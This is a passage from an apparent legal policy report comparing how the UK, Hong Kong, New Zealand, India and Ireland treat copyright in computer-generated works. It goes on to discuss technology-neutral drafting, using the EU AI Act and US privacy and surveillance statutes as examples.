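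Contracts can settle some of this, as they did for films. OpenAI's terms have assigned to users whatever rights the company has in the output. But a contract can transfer copyright only from a person who has it. If a court decides that the author was a deployer who signed nothing, an assignment from the developer transfers no copyright.

### Ten thousand postcards overnight

Suppose a postcard company has built an AI agent on another firm's model and runs it on a third firm's servers. One evening an employee types, "Make 10,000 postcards of seaside towns, all different, by morning." The agent picks the towns and styles, writes its own prompts, discards the failures and saves the rest. Card 7,312 shows Whitby harbour in the style of a linocut. The table treats the card as having no human author and as original enough for copyright.

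| Party | Arrangements test (UK) | Causation test (India) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who typed the instruction | Possible, on the government's view of prompts | Started the process, but chose neither Whitby nor the linocut style |
| Postcard company | Strongest claim: it built the agent, paid for the work and wanted the cards | Strongest claim if responsibility is enough; doubtful if the test requires creative control |
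| Model developer | Made something necessary, but for every customer and not for these cards | Fails: designing the system is not enough |
| Hosting firm | Unlikely: it rented out equipment, like a studio hiring out a camera | Fails: owning the machine is not enough |

Both tests point towards the company, but the arrangements test does so more firmly. The company organised and paid for the 10,000 postcards, as a producer would, and it does not matter that nobody there imagined card 7,312. The result of the causation test depends on which passage of the Registrar's order a court prefers. Thaler had supplied photographs, texts and descriptions for his system, while the company supplied one sentence for 10,000 pictures. If the court insists on creative control over the particular work, the card may have no author, even though the clause is meant to provide one.

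Choosing between the employee and the company would make little difference in Britain, where the company would normally own the copyright and the term would be the same either way. In India the company would normally own it too, but the term runs from the author's death, so it can be calculated only if the author is the employee rather than the company. For that reason alone, an Indian judge might prefer to find that the employee caused the card to be created.

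The result changes if a design studio trained the agent on its own drawings and wrote the agent's rules of composition, while the postcard company only paid a subscription and typed the sentence. The company still has a good claim under the producer's version of the arrangements test, because it commissioned and financed this batch. But the studio has a better claim under the reasoning in *Nova*, because it devised the appearance of the elements and the logic that combines them.

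The causation test divides the studio's and the company's roles differently. Thaler supplied the material, configured the system and started it. Here the studio did the first two and the company did the third. The Indian order does not indicate which of these acts matters most. Acohs had a similar problem in Australia, where two groups had each done part of an author's work and neither qualified as an author. A deeming rule should prevent that outcome, but can do so only if it ranks the contributions.

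### An open standard or a named role

Both tests are open standards that describe a relationship between a person and a work, so a court has to decide who fits. Most other entries in India's list of authors name a role, such as the composer of a musical work or the person taking a photograph.

Named roles are easier to apply but can become outdated. Under the British Act of 1956, the author of a photograph was the person who owned the material on which it was taken, usually the film. That rule was clear, but it would be absurd for a phone that sends its pictures straight to a rented server, because the server's owner would become the author. If the drafters of the 1988 Act had named "the programmer" as the author of a computer-generated work, the rule would have suited Pocket Money but later given the developers of image generators a claim to their customers' pictures. Naming "the operator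 of the computer" would have left courts to choose between the user and the hosting firm.

Parliament's open standard could accommodate a shift in responsibility from programmer to user without an amendment, but nobody could be sure when that shift had happened. Courts fill in the detail of an open standard by deciding cases, and since 1988 the English courts have discussed this one only once, and briefly. Drafters who choose an open standard are relying on future litigation, which may never come if the rule has little commercial value or if parties settle ownership by contract.

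A statute can combine the two methods. British law on recordings names the producer and then defines that role by the arrangements formula, which gives people in the business a familiar label and courts some freedom in unusual cases. A clause on AI output could name the person who gave the instruction as the default author, unless someone else proves they played a larger part in organising the particular work. In the example of the studio's agent, a court would at least know whom to presume the author and who had to prove otherwise.

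The European Union's AI Act assigns safety duties to named roles. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. These rules directly address the chain of firms that the copyright clauses leave out, although the word "substantially" brings back some of the room for interpretation that the named roles remove.

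The better choice depends partly on who bears the uncertainty. The postcard company, the studio and the model developer can agree in advance who will own the cards, so a vague default may do them little harm. A person injured by an AI system usually has no agreement with the firms behind it and may not know which of them did what. So for a rule on liability or safety, naming a role and adding a fallback is worth the risk that the name will become outdated.

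## Judging whether the provisions still work: five countries compared

A rule about technology can become outdated in some respects but not others. The word "computer" has covered every kind of machine since 1988, yet a lawyer in London or Mumbai still can't say with confidence who owns a picture that an AI agent made overnight. Any verdict on the five clauses depends on how much weight each of these facts gets, so it helps to test separately for each way a clause can become outdated.

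### Five tests for an old rule

A rule passes the coverage test if its words reach the new case without a strained reading. It is predictable if two competent lawyers, given the same facts, would reach the same answer. It passes the test of fit if it still fits the surrounding law, which may have changed while the rule stayed the same. It is in use if people sue on it, register works under it or rely on it in contracts. It passes the purpose test if the legislature's reason for making it still holds.

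A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. In 2011 New Zealand created a special procedure for copyright owners to act against people sharing files over networks such as BitTorrent. The procedure still covers BitTorrent, as its drafters intended. But *Policy decisions on copyright including free trade agreement obligations* (2026), a paper for the New Zealand Cabinet from the Office of the Minister of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, describes it as unused, outdated and still imposing compliance costs on internet providers. The Cabinet agreed to repeal it in May 2026. The country's clause on computer-generated works imposes no such ongoing costs, which may be one reason nobody has rushed to review it.

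### How the five clauses perform

All five clauses pass the coverage test. None of the drafters named a type of program, so no one has had to amend the wording to cover image generators or AI agents. The main gap is works that mix human and machine contributions, which the British definition handles badly.

It is hard to predict how any of the clauses would apply. In Britain, a court could decide that the author of a given picture is the user or the firm that adapted the model, or it could find no copyright. In India, the order on Stephen Thaler's picture gives an official ruling on what "causes" means, but its passages conflict and Thaler has appealed. Hong Kong, New Zealand and Ireland seem to have no decisions that apply their clauses.

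The provisions fit worst in Britain and Ireland, where the European test of originality conflicts with a clause for works that have no human author. The conflict is milder in Hong Kong and New Zealand. India's Registrar avoided the conflict by judging originality from the picture alone, but Indian law still has no obvious copyright term for a work whose author is a company.

Use of these clauses is hard to measure. Copyright arises automatically in all five countries, so a business could rely on a clause for years without leaving any public record. Court cases are a poor substitute, because a rule that everyone understands may produce no litigation. The UK government describes the rules in India, New Zealand and Hong Kong as largely untested in the courts, as in Britain. Clarity can't explain this, since nobody claims to understand these clauses well. When the government asked copyright owners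 whether they used the British clause, it got very little evidence that they did.

### The changed economics

Whether the purpose still holds is mainly an economic question. A novelist may take two years to write a book that someone else can copy in a second. Without copyright, the copier could undersell the novelist, who would never earn enough to make up for two years of work. The weather office of the 1980s was in a similar position.

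An AI picture may cost a few pence to make, so a rival who copies it saves little and could have generated a similar one for about the same price. The UK government therefore doubts that wholly AI-generated output involves any market failure for copyright to correct.

This argument is convincing for a single picture, but less so for work that takes a team of AI agents several days, such as a long technical manual that the agents draft, test against the product and revise. If the computing bill runs to thousands of pounds, the publisher faces the same problem as the weather office. Neither the British clause nor the government's argument distinguishes between the manual and the picture.

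The government also points out that the United States and China have no such clause and attract more investment in AI than Britain. This shows that an AI industry can grow without a special right in machine output, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the clause. Both countries have far larger markets and more capital, and Chinese courts have given ordinary copyright to some people who prompt with care.

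Another of the government's reasons is that the database right probably now covers some of the original examples. This right lasts 15 years and requires a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. In a 2004 case about lists of runners in horse races, the European Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data does not count. A weather office obtains its readings from instruments but creates its forecasts by calculation, so the database right may well protect the readings but not the forecast map, which was the output that worried the lobbyists.

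Hong Kong, New Zealand and India have no equivalent of the database right, so a government there could not give this reason for repeal. A business that lost its protection under the clause would also have fewer alternative protections.

| Country | Coverage | Predictability | Fit | Use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Pass | Fail | Fail: conflict with originality | One court ruling; little other evidence | Doubtful: cheap output, partial overlap with the database right |
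| Hong Kong | Pass | Fail | Partial: milder conflict | No known case | Government says it holds, without evidence of use |
| New Zealand | Pass | Fail | Partial: milder conflict | No known case | Undecided |
| India | Pass | Fail, at least until the appeal | Partial: no clear term for a company | One contested application | Unclear |
| Ireland | Pass, including recordings and films | Fail | Fail: conflict with originality, and moral rights apply | No known case | Doubtful for texts and pictures |

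All five clauses succeed if the only test is whether their wording has become obsolete. The clauses in Britain, Hong Kong and New Zealand have almost the same wording and similarly little evidence of use, but the three governments have each reached a different position on them.

### Britain: two reviews and a reversed burden of proof

The UK's Intellectual Property Office consulted between October 2021 and January 2022 on whether to keep the clause, remove it or replace it with a narrower right. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it announced that it would leave the clause unchanged. It had found no evidence that the protection was harmful, and it thought AI was at too early a stage for a proper evaluation.

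The UK government opened a second consultation in December 2024, saying it would prefer to remove the clause unless respondents showed that it did some good. In March 2026 it reported "minimal evidence" that anyone was using the protection or that it had much economic effect, and proposed removal. The 2022 review also had little evidence, but that favoured keeping the clause because the burden of proof was then on those who wanted it removed.

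The government received 11,520 responses to the consultation, which was mostly about training AI models on copyright works. Fewer than half answered the questions on computer-generated works. Of those who answered in the online survey, 78 per cent opposed keeping the current protection. On a separate question, 87 per cent said the legislation would benefit from more legal clarity.

These percentages describe only people who chose to reply, so they don't measure general opinion. Most responses reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on templates that campaigning organisations and individuals had sent round. The 78 per cent is good evidence that organised creators dislike the clause. The 87 per cent is harder to interpret, because people can ask for clarity whether they want the clause rewritten or repealed, and several respondents used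 that question to repeat that they wanted the protection removed.

One result, however, counts against removal. The government asked respondents how removal would affect their own organisations. Only 34 per cent answered, but 41 per cent of them, or about 14 per cent of everyone asked, expected a minor or significant negative effect. Their most common written comment was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better.

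Some respondents may have thought that removing the clause would end protection for work they had made with AI, which it would not. The most popular reform proposal also suggests that respondents misunderstood the clause. It was to protect AI-assisted works but not wholly AI-generated ones, and the government had to explain that removing the clause would do more or less that.

The lack of interest from AI companies is better evidence than the percentages. Few of them gave detailed views, and OpenAI said removing the provision would not affect it. However, if the author is usually whoever typed the prompt, the main beneficiaries are customers of AI companies, such as game studios and greetings-card firms. The UK government concedes that the AI users who responded may not represent all the sectors that use the technology. Its finding of minimal use is plausible, but it has not heard from many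 of the people most likely to have evidence against it.

Britain has a parallel rule for computer-generated designs, which covers the appearance of products. Businesses appear to use this rule rarely, and the government prefers to remove it too unless clear evidence supports keeping it, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *Major changes to UK design law under consultation including AI generated designs*. Another law firm, CMS, supports removal in its *UK Design Law Consultation Spotlight Series*, arguing that generative AI produces material on a scale far beyond what the drafters envisaged in 1988, and that this creates risks for human designers.

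### No British bill so far

The government proposed removing the copyright clause and promised to keep monitoring its use, but gave no date for either. No bill seems to have followed by early December 2026. Sir Alan Campbell (2026), the Leader of the House of Commons, listed the bills for the new parliamentary session on 14 May and included no copyright bill.

The next day the government replied to a House of Lords committee's report on AI and copyright. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* quotes the government as saying that it will not reform copyright "unless or until it is confident" that the changes will meet its objectives. Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* says that there are no current plans to amend copyright legislation.

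In a letter dated 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked a minister where responsibility for AI and copyright now lay after a reorganisation of departments (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Her six questions also covered deepfakes, labelling, licensing and creators' control over their work online, but not computer-generated works.

Repeal would probably take only a few lines of legislation, plus a rule for existing works. The most likely obstacle is that any copyright bill would reopen the argument about training data, which was already a major topic in debates on an earlier data bill. An uncontroversial repeal can be delayed for a long time if it has to go in the same bill as a controversial reform.

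### Hong Kong: a decision to keep the clause

Hong Kong consulted from July to September 2024 and received 62 written submissions. The government's *Enhancement of the Copyright Ordinance regarding Protection for Artificial Intelligence Technology Development* (2025), a paper for legislators, divides them into 24 from copyright owners and their organisations, 11 from the technology industry, 7 from intellectual property practitioners and other lawyers, and 20 from other bodies and individuals.

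Most respondents to the Hong Kong consultation agreed that the Ordinance already protects AI-generated works. A few objected that copyright should be for human authors, and some of those wanted the clause repealed or amended. The contrast with Britain is smaller than it looks, because respondents could agree that the law protects these works without wanting it to. Hong Kong's government began its consultation with the view that existing provisions were adequate, while Britain's began with a preference for removing its provision, and both ended up roughly where they had started.

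In February 2025, the Hong Kong Government gave two main reasons for keeping the clause. It said the clause encourages investment by rewarding people who put effort into the arrangements for a work, and gives them a legal basis for selling the results. It also said that generative AI is still changing quickly and that there is no agreed international standard, so it would not amend the law without sufficient justification. It knew that Britain was considering repeal and said it would watch the outcome.

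The first reason is essentially the British one from 1987, and the paper has no figures on whether anybody in Hong Kong has invested because of the clause. The second is stronger, because Hong Kong's courts may look to English decisions on the same words. Waiting to see what Britain does is therefore an easy way to get information, though it could take a long time.

The Hong Kong government promised non-binding guidelines instead of legislation, with practical suggestions and examples, partly to help with questions of authorship and originality. It does not appear to have published them by early December 2026, almost two years later. *Reviving ‘computer-generated works’* asks whether Hong Kong should adapt the rule itself.

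### New Zealand: a longer term for a right under review

New Zealand's government has not decided whether it wants the protection. In a May 2026 paper, the Office of the Minister of Commerce and Consumer Affairs identified two main unresolved copyright questions about generative AI. The first was about training, and the second was whether AI-generated content should be protected and, if so, who should own it. Since 1994, New Zealand's Copyright Act has contained a clause that settles the second question, at least on paper, but the minister's paper does not mention it. The government is treating the question as open even though the law already has a rule for it, which is good evidence that the rule fails the test of use.

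New Zealand's minister wanted to delay addressing AI until the international position was clearer. On 25 May, ministers added a deadline requiring the minister to report back by 31 March 2027 on a proposed copyright framework for generative AI, according to the New Zealand Cabinet's *Policy Decisions on Copyright including Free Trade Agreement Obligations* (2026). A later Cabinet could change that date. The opposition Labour Party, campaigning in September 2026, promised copyright rules to ensure that creators are paid for their work, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).

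At the same meeting, ministers confirmed plans to lengthen copyright by 20 years, as New Zealand's trade agreements with the UK and the European Union require. The changes must be law by 1 May 2028, according to the business ministry (MBIE) page *Updates to the Copyright Act*.

The extension probably covers computer-generated works, although the New Zealand Cabinet did not name them. Its decision applies to "all categories of works, except communication works", and the Act treats a computer-generated text or picture as a literary or artistic work. This reading is supported by section 5 of the New Zealand Parliament's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership Amendment Act 2018* (2016), as it is now called, which would have expressly extended the term for computer-generated works. Parliament passed that Act to carry out the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement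 that never took effect in its original form. Section 5 cannot come into force unless the original agreement does.

That section would have given more than 20 extra years in some cases. Copyright would have lasted 70 years from the end of the year the work was made or, if the owner published it within 25 years of making it, from the end of the year of publication. If a computer makes a picture in 2030 and its owner first publishes it in 2054, copyright would last until the end of 2124, compared with 2080 under the present Act and 2100 under a simple 20-year extension.

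If the new bill follows the Cabinet's wording, New Zealand will protect machine output for 70 years, partly to honour an agreement with a country that protects it for 50 years and proposes to end that protection. The British Copyright Council's *New Zealand copyright update* says a bill is possible in the first half of 2027, around the time the report on generative AI is due. Parliament could therefore be extending the right while ministers are still deciding whether it should exist. The easiest solution would be to leave computer-generated works out of the extension until they have decided, if the trade agreements allow it.

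### India and Ireland: no settled official view

Indian officials have changed direction more than once. In July 2021 a parliamentary committee recommended a separate category of rights for AI and AI-related inventions. In February 2024 the commerce ministry said existing law was well equipped to protect AI-generated works and no separate category was needed. A year later the ministry's department for industry and internal trade set up an expert committee on generative AI and copyright.

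The first part of that committee's working paper, published in December 2025, proposed a compulsory licence for training AI models, with royalties for copyright owners. It left authorship and copyright in AI output to a second part. The government does not appear to have adopted a new policy on output since then. The closest thing to an official position is still the order in Thaler's case, in which the Registrar treated the clause as working law that can be used to identify a human author. If the Delhi High Court disagrees with the Registrar, the commerce ministry may have to address the clause even if it had not planned to.

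Ireland's government does not seem to have published any view on whether to keep section 21(f). It left the clause unchanged when it amended the Copyright Act in 2019, and again in 2021, when it implemented a European directive on online copyright.

Pressure to change Ireland's clause may come from the EU. Slaughter and May report that the European Commission is reviewing that directive and considering targeted changes to EU copyright law because of AI. If the EU legislated to deny copyright to wholly machine-made texts and pictures, Ireland would have to limit its clause. The clause might still be useful for recordings and films, so an Irish government would need to amend it carefully rather than delete it.

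### The case for keeping the clause

Andrés Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, made the best-known academic case for the British approach in 2017. He considered it the most efficient model and recommended it to other countries, arguing that companies would keep investing in the technology if they knew they could get a return. Because his argument is about incentives, it has the advantage of not depending on whether a machine can be creative.

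One of the works Guadamuz discussed was *The Next Rembrandt*, a portrait that a computer produced in Rembrandt's style in 2016. A team from several organisations had spent about 18 months on it, analysing 346 of his paintings, and a sponsor might reasonably have wanted to own the result. Today anyone can get a portrait in Rembrandt's style from an image generator within a minute. Guadamuz's argument was reasonable for the projects of 2017, but it now supports protecting only the small share of output that is still expensive to produce.

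Even an unused clause can do harm that no one would notice in court. Suppose a teacher finds an AI-made diagram of the heart on a website and wants to put it in a free workbook. In the United States, a wholly machine-made diagram has no copyright. In Britain it might have 50 years of copyright, owned by whoever typed the prompt, and the teacher has no practical way of finding that person. A cautious teacher in Britain would leave the diagram out. This counts against a more modest argument, close to Hong Kong's position, that an unused clause does little harm and may turn out to be useful.

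Some British respondents also feared a flood of protected machine output. Two Americans, Damien Riehl and Noah Rubin, showed how large it could be by having a computer generate about 68 billion short melodies. They did this to help songwriters defend themselves against accusations of copying, and gave up any rights in the melodies. Someone with different motives could try to claim copyright in such a collection under the British clause. The danger is limited because copyright only prevents copying. A songwriter who arrives at the same tune independently has not infringed, but might still have to pay a lawyer to contest the claim.

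### The case for a shorter, narrower right

Some respondents to the British consultation wanted the clause to work more like the right in a sound recording, protecting the particular file the machine produced without stopping anyone from making a similar picture. Some of them suggested a much shorter term, generally between 2 and 10 years, to match the small effort involved.

This would remove the conflict with originality, because a recording does not have to be original. It is also close to what the software lobbyists asked for in the 1980s. Germany already does something similar for pictures: it protects ordinary snapshots for 50 years, even if they are not creative enough for full copyright.

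The date when a machine made a picture matters more under a two-year right than under a 50-year one. The date on a digital file is easy to change, and the owner would have a strong incentive to make the file look newer. A legislature could require owners to register the work or mark it with a date, but it would then need an administrative system for pictures that mostly have little value.

The larger objection is that no one has shown that any right is needed. The European Commission evaluated the database right in 2005 and found no proven effect on the production of databases. A second evaluation, in 2018, was not much more encouraging, but the right is still in force. A new right attracts owners who will defend it, whether or not it achieves its purpose. If a legislature wants to help the publisher of the expensive technical manual, it should at least require proof of substantial investment,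 which would exclude the picture that cost a few pence.

Other respondents wanted creators to share the rights in machine output, or the income from it, when a model had learned from their work. This is a claim about training. A model may have learned from billions of works, and there is no accepted way to work out how much each contributed to one picture.

### The case for repeal

The 2025 archival study argues for repealing the clause because it has little left to cover, since judges proved more generous to automated output than the lobbyists had feared. The British government's argument that such output is cheap to produce also supports repeal.

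Repeal would make the hardest question, how much a person must do to count as the author, more important. A British company that failed to prove human authorship of a text or picture could no longer rely on the clause instead, so it would have more reason to exaggerate what its staff did. A government that repeals the clause should therefore also review the presumption that whoever signs a work is its author, perhaps by requiring anyone who claims copyright in a picture made with AI to explain what they contributed, as the Beijing Internet Court now does.

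Even so, the arguments favour repeal in Britain. In nearly four decades, the courts have rarely mentioned the clause, and the people it was meant to help have hardly defended it. The case for repeal is weaker in Hong Kong and New Zealand, which lack a database right and where the clause may still serve a purpose under the older test of originality. Before repealing it, their governments would need to ask the businesses that generate forecasts, game graphics and technical manuals what they would lose.

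## Choosing the wording: technology-neutral rules and rules that name a technology

The British clause of 1988 has kept its original wording through several generations of computers, but the government wants to repeal it. Drafters often hope that general wording, which they call technology-neutral, will prevent this kind of problem. The term has at least three meanings, and a rule can be neutral in one sense and not in the others.

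### Three meanings of neutrality

Reed (2007) pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that advocates of neutrality use the word in different senses. One is treating rival technologies equally, so that a telecoms regulator does not favour cable over mobile networks. Another is wording rules so that they survive technical change. The third is regulating effects instead of means. For example, a factory must keep its noise below a certain level at the boundary, but the owner decides whether to fit a silencer or build a thicker wall.

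A rule that hotel rooms need "an alarm that will wake a sleeping guest" is neutral in all three senses. The wording of a ban on "electronic cigarettes" covers devices that nobody has invented yet, so it may last for decades. But the ban is not fully neutral, because it treats vaping differently from smoking and depends on the device rather than the harm.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality mainly as a question of how abstract a statute should be. The wording should be general enough to last but specific enough to give people legal certainty. The right balance depends on the rule's goal, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room the rule leaves for interpretation.

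American law tried both approaches with electronic signatures, one of Koops's case studies. In 1995 Utah passed a statute for signatures that used one kind of cryptography, with licensed firms vouching for each signer. Hardly anyone used the scheme, and Utah repealed the law in 2006. Under a federal law of 2000, a court cannot reject a signature solely because it is electronic. That rule can cover a name typed at the end of an email or a signature scrawled on a courier's tablet, neither of which Utah's statute addressed.

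### The case for general wording

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) argues that technological change causes four kinds of legal problem. A new technology may need a rule of its own, it may be unclear how existing rules apply to it, those rules may cover too much or too little, or they may become obsolete. General wording works well when rules would otherwise cover too little or become obsolete. It helps less with uncertainty about how a rule applies, and it can make a rule cover too much.

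American surveillance law shows why officials want technology-neutral rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 treated radio and wire communications differently. By the 2000s, the National Security Agency faced almost no procedural hurdles to intercepting a foreigner's messages if they travelled by satellite, but significant ones if they travelled by fibre-optic cable. Officials asked Congress to make the rules depend on who the target was. Congress did so temporarily in 2007, then in a longer-lasting law in 2008.

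A rule that makes a suspect's privacy depend on how a phone company routes a call is hard to defend. But the law professor Paul Ohm, writing in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010), doubts that Congress understood what it was giving up when it removed such a rule. Officials had said that almost all transoceanic calls went by satellite in 1978, and that the law had therefore drifted from its original meaning. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, called such claims exaggerated, because cables had also carried large numbers of calls. If Kris was right, the legislators of 1978 may have had a reason to distinguish between cable and satellite calls, and their successors removed the distinction without finding out what that reason was.

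General wording also means a legislature has to pass fewer amendments. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", so Congress did not have to amend it to cover the compact disc or the e-book. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that the general tools of the common law can already govern most new technology, and that technology-specific rules tend to be brittle and protect established firms. The disputes over ticket machines and insurance computers support this argument. *Quoine*, the Singapore case on cryptocurrency trades, supports it less well, because a general rule about mistakes was awkward to apply when no human knew about the trade.

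### Objections and replies

A general rule can be hard to apply at its edges. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's well-known example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which may or may not cover an ambulance. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), argues that technology-neutral laws have particularly wide grey areas, and that legislators are too slow to clarify them because they assume such laws need no updating. This uncertainty hurts small firms most. A firm can easily check whether it has installed a required component, but may have to guess which equipment will produce a required result.

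Drafters can reduce the guesswork in a general standard by listing technologies that meet it. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that some regulations do this. A firm that wants certainty can use a listed technology, and a firm with a better idea can try to prove that it also meets the standard.

General rules may also reach cases that the legislature never considered. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to build networks that police could wiretap, mainly because digital telephone switches were hindering lawful taps. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, extended the duty to broadband and to internet calls that connect with the telephone network, despite objections from universities and libraries. Ohm says the law had lost its connection to the evidence Congress had heard.

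That is true, but the regulator heard the objections, and an appeals court reviewed its decision. A duty that covered only telephone switches would have been easy to avoid by calling over the internet. The complaint is more persuasive when nobody reconsiders the rule. *On technology neutral policies for e–identity*, a paper on British identity policy, gives the example of zero-knowledge systems, which can prove that a customer is over 18 without revealing who the customer is. A neutral duty to "verify identity" would cover such a system without accounting for its main advantage.

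Somebody has to decide what a general rule means for each new technology. *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, a thesis from the European University Institute, therefore describes technology-neutral regulation as a form of delegation. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, private standards bodies will supply much of the technical meaning of duties such as "accuracy" and "human oversight". Ohm objects most strongly to delegation in surveillance law, because the agencies that interpret the rules also want more information.

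Delegation is less worrying when courts interpret the rules. Ohm accepts general wording in the American constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, partly because a judge who misunderstands a technology directly affects only the parties to one case, and later judges can correct the error. Such correction requires later cases, and the English courts have had almost no cases on computer-generated works.

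Greenberg also complains that neutrality can favour established businesses, because a rule written around the costs and benefits of old technology may fit a new one poorly. He proposes that copyright owners should control the use of their works only in listed categories of technology and close equivalents. An agency would decide what counted as equivalent, and the provider of a new technology outside the list could usually operate it by paying a fee the agency set.

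Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of this account of the problem but doubts the proposed solution, because a list of categories would replace one unclear boundary with several and tie the law even more closely to current technology. Copyright owners might also have to wait for an agency to confirm that they had any rights. He thinks courts could achieve some of the same benefit by ordering payment instead of shutting down a new service. That seems better, since it adjusts the remedy without requiring anyone to predict the technology.

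### Video tapes and old emails

In 1987 a Washington newspaper obtained a list of films that Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork's household had rented from a local shop. Congress responded with the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which restricts what a "video tape service provider" may disclose about its customers. The term covers businesses that rent, sell or deliver "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials".

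The Act still applies, although video shops have nearly vanished. In 2011 users of the streaming service Hulu sued it under the Act for sharing their viewing choices with other companies. Hulu argued that the law covered only physical objects. A federal court in California disagreed in 2012, because Congress had wanted to protect people's viewing habits whatever the format. The words "or similar" allowed the Act to cover streaming even though it names an outdated technology.

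Hulu won the case in 2015 on a different point. The Act covers only knowing disclosure, and the users could not show that Hulu knew Facebook might combine a user's identity with the title of a video. The Act's definition of "consumer" has also become harder to apply. A video shop's customers came for videos, but a sports league may offer newsletters, tickets and clips on the same website. In 2024 and 2025, two appeals courts disagreed about whether a person who signs up for such a newsletter is a "consumer" under the Act.

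The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 used broad terms such as "electronic communication", which cover modern email, but its warrant rule depended on how people stored email at the time. Investigators needed a warrant to read a message only if a provider had stored it for 180 days or less. For an older message, a subpoena or a court order with a lower standard than a warrant was enough. Storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their mail, so a message left on a provider's computer for six months seemed abandoned. Today it may be a personal letter or a tax return that the owner expects to keep for life.

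The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with this in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The judges held that people reasonably expect their emails to be private, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed warrantless searches of them. They still let prosecutors use the emails, because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

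Kaminski (2023) describes this kind of failure in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*. Lawmakers imagine a setting in which a rule will operate, and the way people use technology can change that setting. The words of the 1986 Act still fitted email, but the setting lawmakers had imagined for the 180-day limit no longer existed. Other parts of the Act were simply difficult. An ACLU brief that calls the Act out of date quotes another appeals court's description of "a confusing and uncertain area of the law".

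One part of the 1986 Act used much narrower wording, regulating pen registers as devices that record the "numbers dialed" on a telephone. Ohm thinks this wording aged unusually well because it covered mobile phones, which were similar enough, but not the internet, which was different enough to need a new debate. Congress held that debate and adopted broader terms in 2001. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset" because the rule expires when the technology changes, which is when legislators have a reason to revisit it.

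Before 2001 the government was already obtaining pen register orders for internet traffic, and the internet provider EarthLink challenged one in 2000 and lost. Congress then made its decision in the six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, a poor time to weigh privacy against security. A narrow rule can force a legislature to revisit a subject, but the legislature may act late or in a panic, and officials may stretch the old wording in the meantime.

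### The AI Act's first draft

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it said its definition of AI aimed to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The definition covered software developed with techniques listed in an annex: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update the list without a new Act.

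Listing techniques is an odd way to make a definition technology-neutral. The AI Act's list was so broad that it would have covered some ordinary statistical software, and several governments and companies wanted to narrow it. *Next steps for the EU's AI Act*, from the Finnish research organisation VTT, concluded that the trouble over the definition showed how hard it is to regulate specific technologies, and recommended keeping the rules as neutral as possible.

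But the draft's biggest gap came from its most neutral part, which based duties on what a system was for. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed strict requirements on high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or marking exams. Chatbots had to tell people that they were machines, and most other systems had no new duties. Providers classified each system by its "intended purpose".

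A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. If a small recruitment firm had used another company's language model to build a tool for ranking CVs, the 2021 draft would have made the firm the provider of a high-risk system, with duties covering the quality of training data it had never seen. The company that chose the data and trained the model might have had no duties, because it had sold a tool for generating text.

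OpenAI had already been offering developers access to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, since 2020. But the drafters had imagined AI as a set of products, each with one job, much as the British drafters of 1988 had imagined a weather-map program.

### What the legislators rewrote

EU governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT appeared but at first chose to leave it open. Under a draft they discussed in November 2021, supplying a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the supplier under the Act. By December 2022 they had added duties for such systems, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of the underlying models.

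France, Germany and Italy resisted the new duties late in the negotiations, arguing that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They were appealing to neutrality in the sense of regulating effects instead of means. Supporters of the duties could have appealed to neutrality in the sense of durability, because a law that missed the most important AI systems of 2023 would not last long.

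The version adopted in 2024 dropped the list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The drafters also removed a requirement that humans define the system's objectives, which can now be "explicit or implicit". This helps the definition cover systems whose goals emerge from training.

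The legislators kept the classes based on use and added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, defined by their "significant generality" and ability to perform many different tasks. Developers must document these models, give information to the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that may pose systemic risks have further duties, which a compute threshold can trigger.

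The final Act therefore defines AI in more general terms than the draft did, and it adds extra duties for one kind of AI. Both changes made it better suited to the technology, but VTT's advice would have produced only the first. The broad definition still needs interpretation. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude traditional chess programs, which many people in 1988 would have called AI.

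*LLMs Meet the AI Act* uses the Act's history to warn against revising legislation too often as technology advances. The warning is fair, but the EU was lucky that its bill was still unfinished and could be rewritten. A legislature that had already passed the 2021 text would have needed a second Act.

### Placing the clause on computer-generated works

The clause on computer-generated works is neutral in only one of the three senses. Its wording survives changes in technology because it names the computer but no method of computing. It does not treat rival tools equally, since it would exclude a pattern that a mechanical device produced without a computer. Nor does it depend on effects, since cheap and costly works are equally eligible.

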